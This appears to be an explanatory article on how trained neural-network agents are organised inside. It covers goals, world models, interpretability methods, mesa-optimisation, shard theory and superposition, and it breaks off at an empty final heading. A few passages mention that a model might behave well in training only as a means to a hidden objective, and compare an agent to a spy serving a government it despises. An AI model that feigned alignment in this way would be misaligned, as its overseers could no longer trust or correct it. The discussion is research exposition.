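# How Trained Neural-Network Agents Are Organised Inside: Goals, World Models and Modules

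## What does it mean to ask how a trained agent is organised inside?

A neural-network agent is a trained computer system that chooses actions, or writes text that serves as actions, in a way that tends to bring about some outcomes over others. Examples include programs that play video games and language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Developers design the training process that produces an agent's internal mechanisms, but they do not write its goals or plans into it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that in almost all cases developers do not understand what training has produced. Asking how an agent is organised inside means asking what training built, which might be a stored goal and a way of planning towards it, or many separate habits.

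Suppose a developer trains an agent to reach a reward square in a maze. The agent receives a picture of the whole maze and moves one square at a time. In every training maze, the reward is somewhere towards the top right. After enough training, the agent reaches the reward quickly every time. At least two internal designs could produce this behaviour.

One design is the route planner. Part of its network encodes where the reward is, another part holds a map of the walls, and a third compares routes across the map and outputs the first step of the shortest one. The other design, the rule follower, uses several hundred local rules instead of a map or route comparisons. For example, it prefers the passage that leads up or right at a fork, goes back to the last fork at a dead end, and steps towards the reward if it is within three squares and no wall is in the way. With enough rules tuned to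 mazes of this kind, it makes the same moves as the route planner.

If the reward is moved to the bottom-left corner, the route planner registers the new location and heads for it. The rule follower still goes to the top right, unless it happens to pass close to the reward. But an agent that goes to the top right could also be a route planner whose goal is "the top-right corner" instead of "the reward", since the two coincided throughout training. A new wall across the usual way up would help to tell that planner from the rule follower. The planner would find a detour to its corner, while the rules might send the agent back and forth in front of the wall. However, a rule follower with a good rule for detours would pass that test too. Behaviour narrows down the possible designs but rarely leaves only one, which is the reason for looking inside. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving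 Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) does this for a real agent with this training history.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a long calculation that consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

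a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where b is an adjustable constant and a is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the activations of earlier ones. In the maze agent the first layer receives the picture and the last gives a score to each possible move. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. An agent's lasting habits are therefore in its weights, and any record of where the reward is in this particular maze has to be in its activations.

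Training usually starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss L, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce it, replacing each weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Nothing in the procedure refers to goals or maps. Joe Carlsmith stresses in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023) that the gradient reflects only the effect of tiny changes, so training cannot jump to a redesigned network merely because it would score better; a path of small improvements has to lead there. He adds that intuitions about which paths exist are unreliable when a network has so many weights to vary.

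Reinforcement learning trains an agent by adjusting its weights so that actions that lead to more reward become more probable. This produces a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. A model-free agent learning to solve a maze is given neither a simulator of the maze nor a procedure for comparing routes. Other agents have a planner in their code. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, runs a hand-written search that tries out sequences of moves under the rules of the game and uses a trained network to judge the positions. We know that AlphaZero plans from DeepMind's published description of the algorithm, without examining its weights. A model-free agent plans only if training has produced a planner in its weights, and researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it has.

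Language models begin with pretraining, in which gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further using examples of good answers, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where software can check the result. The model becomes an agent when other software carries out what it writes. It is a harder case than the maze agent because pretraining has filled it with information about people's goals and plans, so a goal represented somewhere in the network may not be the one that steers the model.

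### Clean and tangled organisation

The route planner has a clean organisation, in which the goal, world model and decision process are separate parts and a developer could change any of them alone. If the developer overwrote the stored location, the agent would use the same map and route-finder to go somewhere else. In a tangled organisation these functions mix, so changing one disturbs the others. The rule follower is tangled and has no separate part that is the goal. Its rule "Prefer up or right" combines a guess about where rewards lie, a generalisation about mazes and an instruction to move. Making the agent avoid the reward would mean rewriting most of its rules.

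*Scheming AIs* draws much the same line between a "goal slot" and the "goal-pursuing engine" it is attached to, and treats the difference as a matter of degree. Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way through a task they have never met, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar. One of his examples shows how competence can suffer when values and skills are not separate. An animal-rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. He will probably do the job worse than an equally able colleague who enjoys the work, because compassion affects how he handles the animals and what distracts him.

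Two networks with identical output can still be far apart on this range. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so researchers can also draw what any one neuron does across the whole image. One skull came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred images by picking the ones they liked. The researchers trained another network by gradient descent to reproduce that skull, and its picture matched. The follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), reports that neurons in Picbreeder networks often correspond to recognisable features of the image, and that altering one weight tends to change the picture in a meaningful way. In the gradient-trained copies, the neurons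 form a patchwork, and the same kind of alteration produces incoherent changes.

Kumar and colleagues compare the disorderly kind of network to spaghetti code and distinguish two faults in it: fracture, where several unconnected mechanisms do what could be one function, and entanglement, where functions that ought to be independent affect each other. A maze agent could have either fault alone. For example, it would be fractured but not entangled if it used separate route-finders for the left and right halves of the maze and kept both separate from the goal. Kumar and colleagues studied toy networks that draw one image each, so their comparison shows that networks with the same behaviour can be orderly or disorderly inside, but it is a poor guide to which a large agent is.

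### Four separate questions

Asking whether a network is "organised" can mean any of four things, and arguments go wrong when people treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

- Are the parts intelligible? That is, can a person say what a given part responds to and what it does?
- Are the functions separable? Could a researcher disable route-finding and leave the recognition of walls intact?
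- Is there a world model, an internal representation of states and of how they change, which the network uses to predict or choose?
- Is there an explicit objective? Does some identifiable part hold a goal that other parts consult when they choose actions?

The rule follower could do well on intelligibility and badly on everything else if each of its rules translated into plain English but it had no map or goal. Separable functions can also be unintelligible. A block of neurons might do all the route-finding, so that removing it leaves every other ability intact, and still work by a method nobody recognises. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines "concept" to allow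 for concepts that have no natural description in human terms.

An agent can also have an explicit objective or a world model without having the other. For example, an agent might store the reward's location and always step in whichever direction brings it closer in a straight line. Its objective is explicit, since changing the stored location changes where it goes. But it has no representation of where its moves lead, so the first wall in its way will stop it for good. Conversely, a network might be able to predict what a maze will look like after any move, but choose its own moves by habit, without using those predictions.

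Researchers disagree about whether an agent's goals can be determined objectively. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by probing internal states, and that both approaches have trouble defining what counts as a goal. They prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. Their argument is strong against a general claim that a system is or isn't goal-directed, but weaker against a narrow claim, such as that certain activations encode the reward's location and that overwriting them redirects the agent, because an experiment can refute a claim like that.

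### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. With the maze agent, they would run thousands of mazes, record the activations h of one layer and label each record with the reward's position. They would then fit a probe such as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's weights and g turns scores into a predicted position. If the probe gets the position right in new mazes, the information is available in that layer.

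However, a powerful probe can succeed by computing the property itself. The picture of the maze already contains the reward's position, so a large classifier attached to an early layer might locate the reward without the network having done so. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and training the same kind of probe on random labels as a control. The difference in accuracy, called selectivity, indicates how much the probe's success reflects the network rather than the probe's own capacity. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the network may represent the property in a form too complex for the probe to detect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate text grids and tried to recover each cell's contents from the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids,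 a linear probe reached 39.1% accuracy and a probe with a hidden layer reached 75.7%. Probes are also limited to the properties that researchers choose to look for.

Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see how behaviour changes. If the maze agent wanders once a group of neurons is off, it needed those neurons for something. But they may have represented the walls as well as the reward, or the zeros may have been so unlike normal activations that later layers malfunctioned. Single neurons are often the wrong parts to remove, because on the superposition hypothesis features share neurons, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate the features. A part may also matter even if removing it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup components in language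 models, which contribute little until another part fails and then take over its function. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching replaces activations with ones recorded in another run, whereas ablation deletes them. Suppose two mazes have the same walls, but the reward is at the top left in the first and at the bottom right in the second. A researcher records the agent's activations in the first maze, then runs the agent in the second while overwriting one group of activations with the recorded ones. If the agent sets off for the top left, where the second maze has no reward, that group carries the reward's location and later parts of the network act on it. The walls can't explain the change because they were the same in both runs, a control that ablation doesn't provide.

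Copying from a run that succeeds into one that fails tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show with simple logic circuits that the two tests can give different answers. Suppose the maze agent needs both the reward's location and the wall map to choose a step, and the two runs differ in both. Copying either one from the failing run breaks the choice, but copying only one from the successful run does not restore it. If the network instead holds two copies of the location and needs only one, spoiling a single copy has no effect, but restoring a single copy is enough to repair the choice. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could therefore miss part of the mechanism. Even together, the tests cover only what differed between the chosen runs, on inputs of that kind.

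Steering changes an agent's activations during a run to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A common method averages the activations over mazes with the reward on the left, subtracts the average over mazes with the reward on the right, and adds a multiple of the difference, v, to the activations h, giving h + αv. If the agent then goes left more often, v influences its choice, but this doesn't show how the agent chooses without steering. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may alter several features together, or work through a pathway that does not correspond to any clean mechanism, and that a vector that works on one task may fail on another.

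### Represented and used

A network can represent something without using it. The maze agent's layers might preserve the colour of the walls because it was in the input image, and a probe could then read the colour even if none of the agent's moves depended on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examines this gap in language networks. For example, a probe may find the tense of the main verb in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, even if the judgement doesn't depend on tense. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review by Yonatan Belinkov, notes that researchers have taken good probe results to mean anything from "the information is extractable" to "this is how the network does its task". *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's activations even though the model's output was wrong.

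Showing that an agent uses a piece of information requires an intervention, such as patching or amnesic probing. Amnesic probing removes the direction w that a probe has found from the activations, so that h becomes h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If the maze agent can no longer find its way without the direction for the reward's location, it was using that direction, provided the removal took out nothing else. If its behaviour doesn't change, it may be using a second copy of the information.

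The grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues illustrate the gap. Their probe used a few tokens from just before the model began to reason, and it placed the goal, on average, within two squares of its true position. They then ran preliminary patching tests with grids in which they had moved the goal or the agent. Patching a single layer at tokens like these had no effect on the model's moves. Patching worked only across all layers at once, and only at the tokens that spelled out the grid or at the last token before the move. The location the probe read may be a by-product, or one of many copies.

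On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that the probe decoded. The researchers infer that many of the model's failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. This inference assumes that the model acts on the decoded map, which the patching tests have not shown.

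## Why might training produce one explicit goal, or many separate habits?

Before they had much evidence about the insides of trained agents, researchers predicted what they would find by reasoning from how training works. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument for expecting something like the route planner. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who started the shard theory research programme in 2022, expect many separate influences on an agent's choices, each tied to its own contexts. The disagreement depends on whether training favours short programs or fast ones, how varied the training tasks are, and how much of what an agent learns early survives to the end.

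### Search as a compressed policy

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and its objective a mesa-objective. The route planner would be a mesa-optimiser. Developers don't write the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the reward they chose.

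One reason to expect mesa-optimisers is that search can be a compressed version of a complicated policy. A general procedure for solving any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one, so training that favours short programs might find the general procedure even if it only ever used one maze. Chess has far too many positions for a network to store a good move for each, but looking ahead, guided by learned judgement, works across all of them. The argument doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where a few rules give perfect play, or to memorising random labels, which have no structure to exploit.

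Their other argument concerns where the work of finding good actions happens. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Building a network that can contribute x bits of its own by searching costs f(x). The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuned habits, which training has to spread over all N situations. Each situation therefore gets

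(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 100 bits of training. With 10 mazes, using all the training on habits gives each maze 100 bits, while using it all on search gives each maze 10. With 1,000 mazes, habits give each maze one bit, but search still gives 10 because the network searches afresh in each maze. At 100 mazes, both give 10 bits per maze.

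Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. Its conclusion depends most on the assumption that every situation needs completely different behaviour. But a rule like "go back to the last fork at a dead end" is useful in nearly every maze, so training has to learn it only once, not N times. The result should therefore depend on how many situations the shared rules fail to cover, which could be a small number even in a large set of tasks.

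Search can be described briefly, but it is also slow to run. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimisers and a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance during training. They thought a network of tuned heuristics was the more likely result for many models of 2019, which used far more computation in training than in running. A standard network's number of layers also limits how many steps it can take before it produces an output. Memory loosens this limit by letting an agent store intermediate results, and a language model that reasons in text before it acts has a memory of this kind. But *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that even a heavy penalty on running time would not rule out a model that behaves well in training only as a means to some other objective.

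### Planning through subproblems

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that efficient search rules out many plans at each step. People who doubt that networks learn to search often have guess-and-check in mind, which means generating complete plans, scoring them all and keeping the best. That is too slow for most real problems. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store narrows the options instead. Their calendar is full and there are shops everywhere, so they look for a free hour first and then pick whichever shop is nearby. When they remember that the frozen food has to go straight home, they move the trip to the end of the day.

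Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. Such a process can call itself to solve subproblems. For example, to find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination.

Wentworth argues that one search process could serve many goals, even though efficient search needs heuristics and heuristics tend to be specialised. First, an agent can generate heuristics by temporarily ignoring constraints. The shortest path through a maze without walls is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide to where to explore first. Second, many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person should check the calendar first whether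 they are planning a meeting or a holiday. One search routine with a stock of such heuristics could therefore be more compact than a separate routine for every goal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, challenged this in an exchange about Wentworth's proposal to redirect an agent by changing what its search aims at. Shah asked Wentworth to distinguish an agent that sometimes calls a search routine from an agent that is one big search. The big search only ever has one goal, so Shah asked why gradient descent wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. For example, an agent trained only to reach the exit gains nothing from being able to plan a route to anywhere else.

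Wentworth replied that he was thinking of something closer to the agent that calls a routine, and that its subgoals vary even if its final goal never does. To reach the exit, the agent must first reach a certain gap, and to reach that gap it must reach a certain corridor. A routine that takes any destination can handle all of these. Shah agreed that a network could plausibly learn this design and said that recursion was the main thing he had left out. But he still expected trained systems to be heavily tuned to their domains and to use search only in a cursory way. They disagreed similarly about people. Shah doubted that anyone could easily redirect an adult's planning by editing their brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though he conceded that most people mostly act on stored answers.

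Recursion is a good answer to Shah's question, but only for networks that can run the same routine repeatedly. Ivan Vendrov pointed out in a comment on Wentworth's post that this favours recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, over transformers, the architecture of most language models. Within one pass through a transformer, information only moves forward through the layers. If the network needs a routine at three stages, training has to build it three times, which removes much of the benefit of reusing it.

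Vendrov also rejects the premise that training favours short programs. Wentworth argues that a policy which needs few parameters leaves the others free to vary, so it takes up more of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov answers that gradient descent, combined with the usual penalty on large weights, finds networks with small weights, which don't necessarily have short descriptions. He adds that if most parameters were free, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they managed a factor of only about two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may come to nearly the same thing, and that a network with half its directions free is already a very broad target for training. The exchange ended there, so it remains open whether gradient descent favours short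 programs, as the compression argument assumes.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, gave an argument for search that does not depend on search being compact. An agent that keeps meeting new kinds of situation cannot have memorised the right responses to them, so if failure has serious consequences, it benefits directly from general problem-solving. This is probably the better argument, and it implies that the variety of training matters more than any bias towards simplicity.

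### What reinforcement strengthens

*Shard Theory* describes the programme's aim as explaining how an agent's learned values depend on its schedule of reinforcement. The reasoning begins with the training update. In the common policy-gradient methods, each weight w changes after an action roughly as follows:

w ← w + η·A·∂log π(a|s)/∂w

Here π(a|s) is the probability the agent gave to action a in situation s, η is the step size, and A measures how much better things turned out than expected. Reward enters only through A, which sets how far the update raises or lowers the probability of that action. The agent need not observe the reward or represent it at all. Turner concludes that nobody should assume an agent wants reward just because reward trained it. He and Pope, with others in the programme, make a series of more specific claims:

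- Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward by putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise trash and its tendency to grab it.
- An agent consists largely of shards, which are learned computations that influence decisions in particular contexts. A baby that has enjoyed juice acquires a juice shard, which becomes active when a juice bottle is in view.
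- Most shards concern things in the agent's world model. The juice shard is about juice, and only rarely would a shard be about a taste or about reward itself.
- Shards influence a planner, and by default do no planning of their own. The juice shard might bring a memory of drinking juice to mind, because doing so led to juice in the past.
- Shards that act strategically tend to gain influence. A health shard that steers someone away from the sweet shop also deprives their sweet-eating shard of reinforcement.
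- Early experience has lasting effects, so agents with the same architecture can end up with different values. The architecture itself matters relatively little.
- Developers could learn to produce the values they want by choosing the training schedule, even without a reward function that would be safe to maximise.

Turner and Pope give much the same account of human values. The resulting agent is more capable than the rule follower because it has a world model and a planner, but it has no single objective that governs every choice.

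Hubinger and colleagues agree that a trained agent need not pursue reward. On their account, the agent's learned goal, or mesa-objective, drives its behaviour once training ends. Switching off the reward would therefore leave an agent with a single learned goal acting as before, just as it would an agent made of shards. So an agent's indifference to reward is not evidence that it has shards rather than a single learned goal.

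*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes how habits could build up step by step. At first the agent acts more or less at random. An action that happens to reach a rewarding state becomes more likely in that context, then so does an action that leads to that context, and so on backwards from the reward. The resulting agent acts sensibly in each context without representing the outcome. Its author finds it much less clear how the same updates would build a planner, because they would have to improve a search procedure when they could add another useful habit instead. Hubinger and colleagues similarly point out that a network may need a large part of a search algorithm before it gains anything from it, while gradient descent follows small improvements.

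The account of backward-growing habits is the most convincing part of shard theory, but it is close to a description of what policy gradients do. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* accepts the definition of shards but has trouble deriving predictions from the theory that are both falsifiable and non-obvious. Turner has said that calling it a theory may have been a mistake. At the end of 2022, it had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. It also offered little explanation of how simple rules such as "if a diamond is near, go to it" turn into strategic shards that compete for control.

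Critics of shard theory also expect varied training to weed out idiosyncratic values, and perhaps to favour agents that pursue reward directly, because fewer stand-ins for reward keep working as tasks multiply. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red, so that seeking red things earns as much reward as seeking doors. Once blue doors and red furniture are added, an agent that seeks red things earns less than one that seeks doors. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it, such as getting the trash into the bin. This weakens the inference to reward-seeking, but gives less support to the claim that many idiosyncratic values survive, since broad training would still remove the ones that reduce reward.

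Small networks that learn modular addition give mixed evidence on the claims about experience and architecture. One-layer transformers solved the problem with three to five key frequencies, while a simpler kind of network of similar size used up to 50. Transformers that differed only in their random starting weights also ended up using different frequencies. So the outcome depends on the path training takes, as Turner and Pope expect, but also on architecture and chance, which would make it harder to produce chosen values through the schedule alone.

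Turner has withdrawn his argument that agents, like children, would come to value ordinary things early in training, before they had any concept of reward, leaving reward-seeking little chance to become their main motive. Language models learn the concept in pretraining, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not make reward their primary goal.

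### From separate habits to shared planning

Habits may not stay separate. Suppose someone has learned to be on guard when they hear crunching noises at night in an unfamiliar forest. The habit alone helps only when they hear the noises. Once they understand that it helps them avoid an ambush, they can also camp away from a noisy waterfall, watch for movement in the grass and warn their children. A large collection of habits holds a lot of such knowledge. If it all goes into one world model, a shared planner can use it for any purpose.

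Some researchers go further and expect an advanced agent to treat the aims behind its habits as hints about broader aims, moving from avoiding ambushes to staying alive and eventually to a single overall goal. Training would favour each step because broader aims would help the agent cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

The case for pooling knowledge is much stronger than the case for merging goals. An agent that values diamonds and ice cream gains by using the same map to find both, but it may not value them for the sake of any deeper goal. Defenders of the argument for merging goals accept this and suggest that the agent would work out how much of one to trade for the other. The agent would then have a shared planner serving several values, which both sides could accept. Critics also object that the argument relies on which agent would score best, when the question is which agents a series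 of small updates can produce.

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to find simple proxies first. An agent that pursues a proxy needs to predict only how its actions affect the proxy, whereas one that pursues the true objective must also know how the proxy affects that objective. Proxies also save computation later on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes, and so has to work out that stubbing a toe would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply dislikes pain has more computation left for planning. So even if training produces an explicit goal, the goal that a researcher finds may be a proxy for the true objective.

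### How messy agents can still be competent

Carlsmith calls the tangled kind of agent "messy", and expects AI systems of around human ability, and somewhat beyond it, to remain at least partly messy. Explicit reasoning about means and ends helps an agent adapt to many environments, but local heuristics let it act quickly in a limited range of them. A trader with the right instincts for the bond market will often outperform one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency. He thinks relying more on explicit reasoning will not always improve performance, because every agent has limited resources and experience.

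Messy agents can still pursue goals competently. People often do an unfamiliar task fairly well on the first attempt, even though they do much of it by intuition and follow rules like "honesty is the best policy" that they seldom check against their final goals. Carlsmith notes that spies can perform well inside governments they despise, so an agent can do a job well without sharing its purpose. He therefore sees messiness as compatible with the usual worries about power-seeking AI.

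A messy agent's goals are harder for training to change than a clean agent's. In a clean agent, a small update could replace the goal, and the rest of the network would immediately work towards the new one. In a messy agent, training would have to change heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention together. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that no goal predicts an advanced agent's behaviour outside training. He gives AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, as a partial example, because it adapts flexibly in some ways that tend to win but is brittle in others.

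### Predictions that could tell the views apart

An agent could score well in training under any of these accounts, so the useful experiments are those that intervene on the agent. Suppose researchers overwrite the activations that encode a maze agent's destination. If the agent uses one explicit objective, it should head for the new destination from anywhere in the maze and find its way around unfamiliar walls. If several shards drive it, the edit should change its behaviour only in some contexts, and researchers should be able to weaken one attraction without affecting another. A partial change would be ambiguous, because a planner that stores several copies of its goal might respond in the same way.

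Another test is to give the agent extra computation steps before it moves. An agent that searches can use them to improve its plan, especially in an unfamiliar position, as researchers have found in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. An agent that relies on fixed habits should benefit little from the extra steps.

The views also differ on what happens when researchers change the training. Under Hubinger and colleagues' model, a network that trains on ten thousand mazes should do more internal search than one that trains on ten, unless shared rules also solve the additional mazes. Turner and Pope's account predicts that agents that earn the same rewards in a different order can keep different preferences, whereas strong selection for one objective should make those differences fade. If habits do come to use shared knowledge, copies of the agent saved early in training should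 contain separate rules, and later copies should contain a shared planner whose removal disrupts many behaviours at once.

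## What are the basic working parts of a trained network?

The tests that could distinguish a planner from a collection of habits all involve changing part of a network and watching what the agent does, so researchers must first decide what counts as a part. Although neurons are the obvious choice, because the network computes with them, the same network can look disorganised when studied neuron by neuron and orderly when studied in some other set of units.

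Suppose two neurons in a maze agent carry two features, L for "the reward is on the left" and W for "there is a wall ahead", and their activations are

a₁ = L + W and a₂ = L − W.

The first neuron's activation rises with both features, while the second's rises with L and falls with W. Each neuron alone therefore responds to a mixture of rewards and walls. But half the sum of the two activations is exactly L, and half the difference is exactly W, so the network represents the features separately, along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists this kind of misalignment as one way they can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

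### More features than neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Nick Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that examples like this convinced much of the field, including him, that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons stores several features across the same neurons. This works as long as those features rarely occur together.

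Three features can share two activations if each gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

When only B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A later layer can check for each feature by taking the dot product of these activations with the feature's direction, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. This gives about 1 for B and −0.5 for both A and C. If the layer turns negative values into zero, only B is left.

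When A and B occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, so the right features are identifiable, but at half their strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out and the information is lost. If each feature is present independently 1% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 3 cases in 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature with only occasional errors.

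Neither activation has a single meaning in this scheme. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C, while the second is zero for A and differs between B and C. Changing the axes can't give each of the three features its own axis, as it could for the rewards and walls, because a two-dimensional space has only two independent axes. Since many arrangements would work almost equally well, a researcher would learn very little from knowing which features share a neuron.

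### Undoing superposition with a second network

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the original features. It takes a list of activations x, converts it into a longer list f, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = g(W₁(x − b) + c), x̂ = W₂f + b.

The entries of f are called latents, and the function g leaves most of them at zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to bring the reconstruction x̂ closer to x while allowing only a few latents to be active at once. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn two activations into three latents, and the input (−0.5, 0.87) would activate only the latent for B.

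Sparse autoencoders have worked to some extent on InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and revealed curve detectors that earlier work on neurons had missed. Language models have been harder. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model, and how a latent that seemed to mean "God" could also activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

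A more basic problem is telling whether the latents reflect anything the network learned. Researchers often score them automatically. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. It then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages are the ones that activate the latent. If its judgements are accurate, the latent counts as interpretable.

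Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. The trained and random versions of the largest model got similar scores. The scores fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word received a fresh random input vector.

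A random network can score well because it still passes on some of the structure of its input. If the word "river" always enters as the same vector, it tends to produce similar activations in later layers, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for "river" even from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct words activate each latent. In trained networks this number grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract features, while latents from random networks still responded to only one or a few words. A good score therefore shows that an explanation fits a latent, but researchers need a comparison with a random network to attribute the latent to training.

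### The return to neurons

Autoencoders are also only approximations of the networks they describe, and this gave researchers a reason to look at neurons again. In a transformer, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a bank of neurons. Each MLP neuron multiplies its activation aᵢ by a fixed list of numbers wᵢ and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. The whole bank therefore contributes

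a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoders had used this sum, which mixes the neurons' contributions. They used the separate activations a₁ to aₙ instead. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do", even though the nearest noun is plural.

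For each kind of sentence, they looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour. They tested each circuit by replacing every unit outside it with that unit's average activation and checking whether the preference for the right verb remained. They then averaged out the circuit instead, to check that the preference disappeared. Circuits found using separate activations were about 100 times smaller than those found using the sum. With a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and neurons did as well as autoencoder latents.

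So one can describe this behaviour with a short list of neurons, without training a second network. Those neurons may still be hard to interpret, though, and agreement in templated sentences is a simple task. Arora and colleagues also studied a harder task, in which the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

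Cammarata makes a much broader claim, that the neurons of modern networks are mostly readable as they are. He re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it responds to V shapes. The *Hindustan Times* article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

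He explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins responding to things related to what it already responds to. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a small extension of the last, but the resulting mixture looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the steps.

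Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. This fits recursive generalization better than superposition, which predicts that networks with fewer neurons should have stranger mixtures of unrelated features. He also found that changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, made 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. This is his best evidence that the original's neurons were hard to interpret because its deep layers had learned poorly. These results may not carry over to language models, which have far more to store than an image classifier like InceptionV1.

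### How many neurons have one job?

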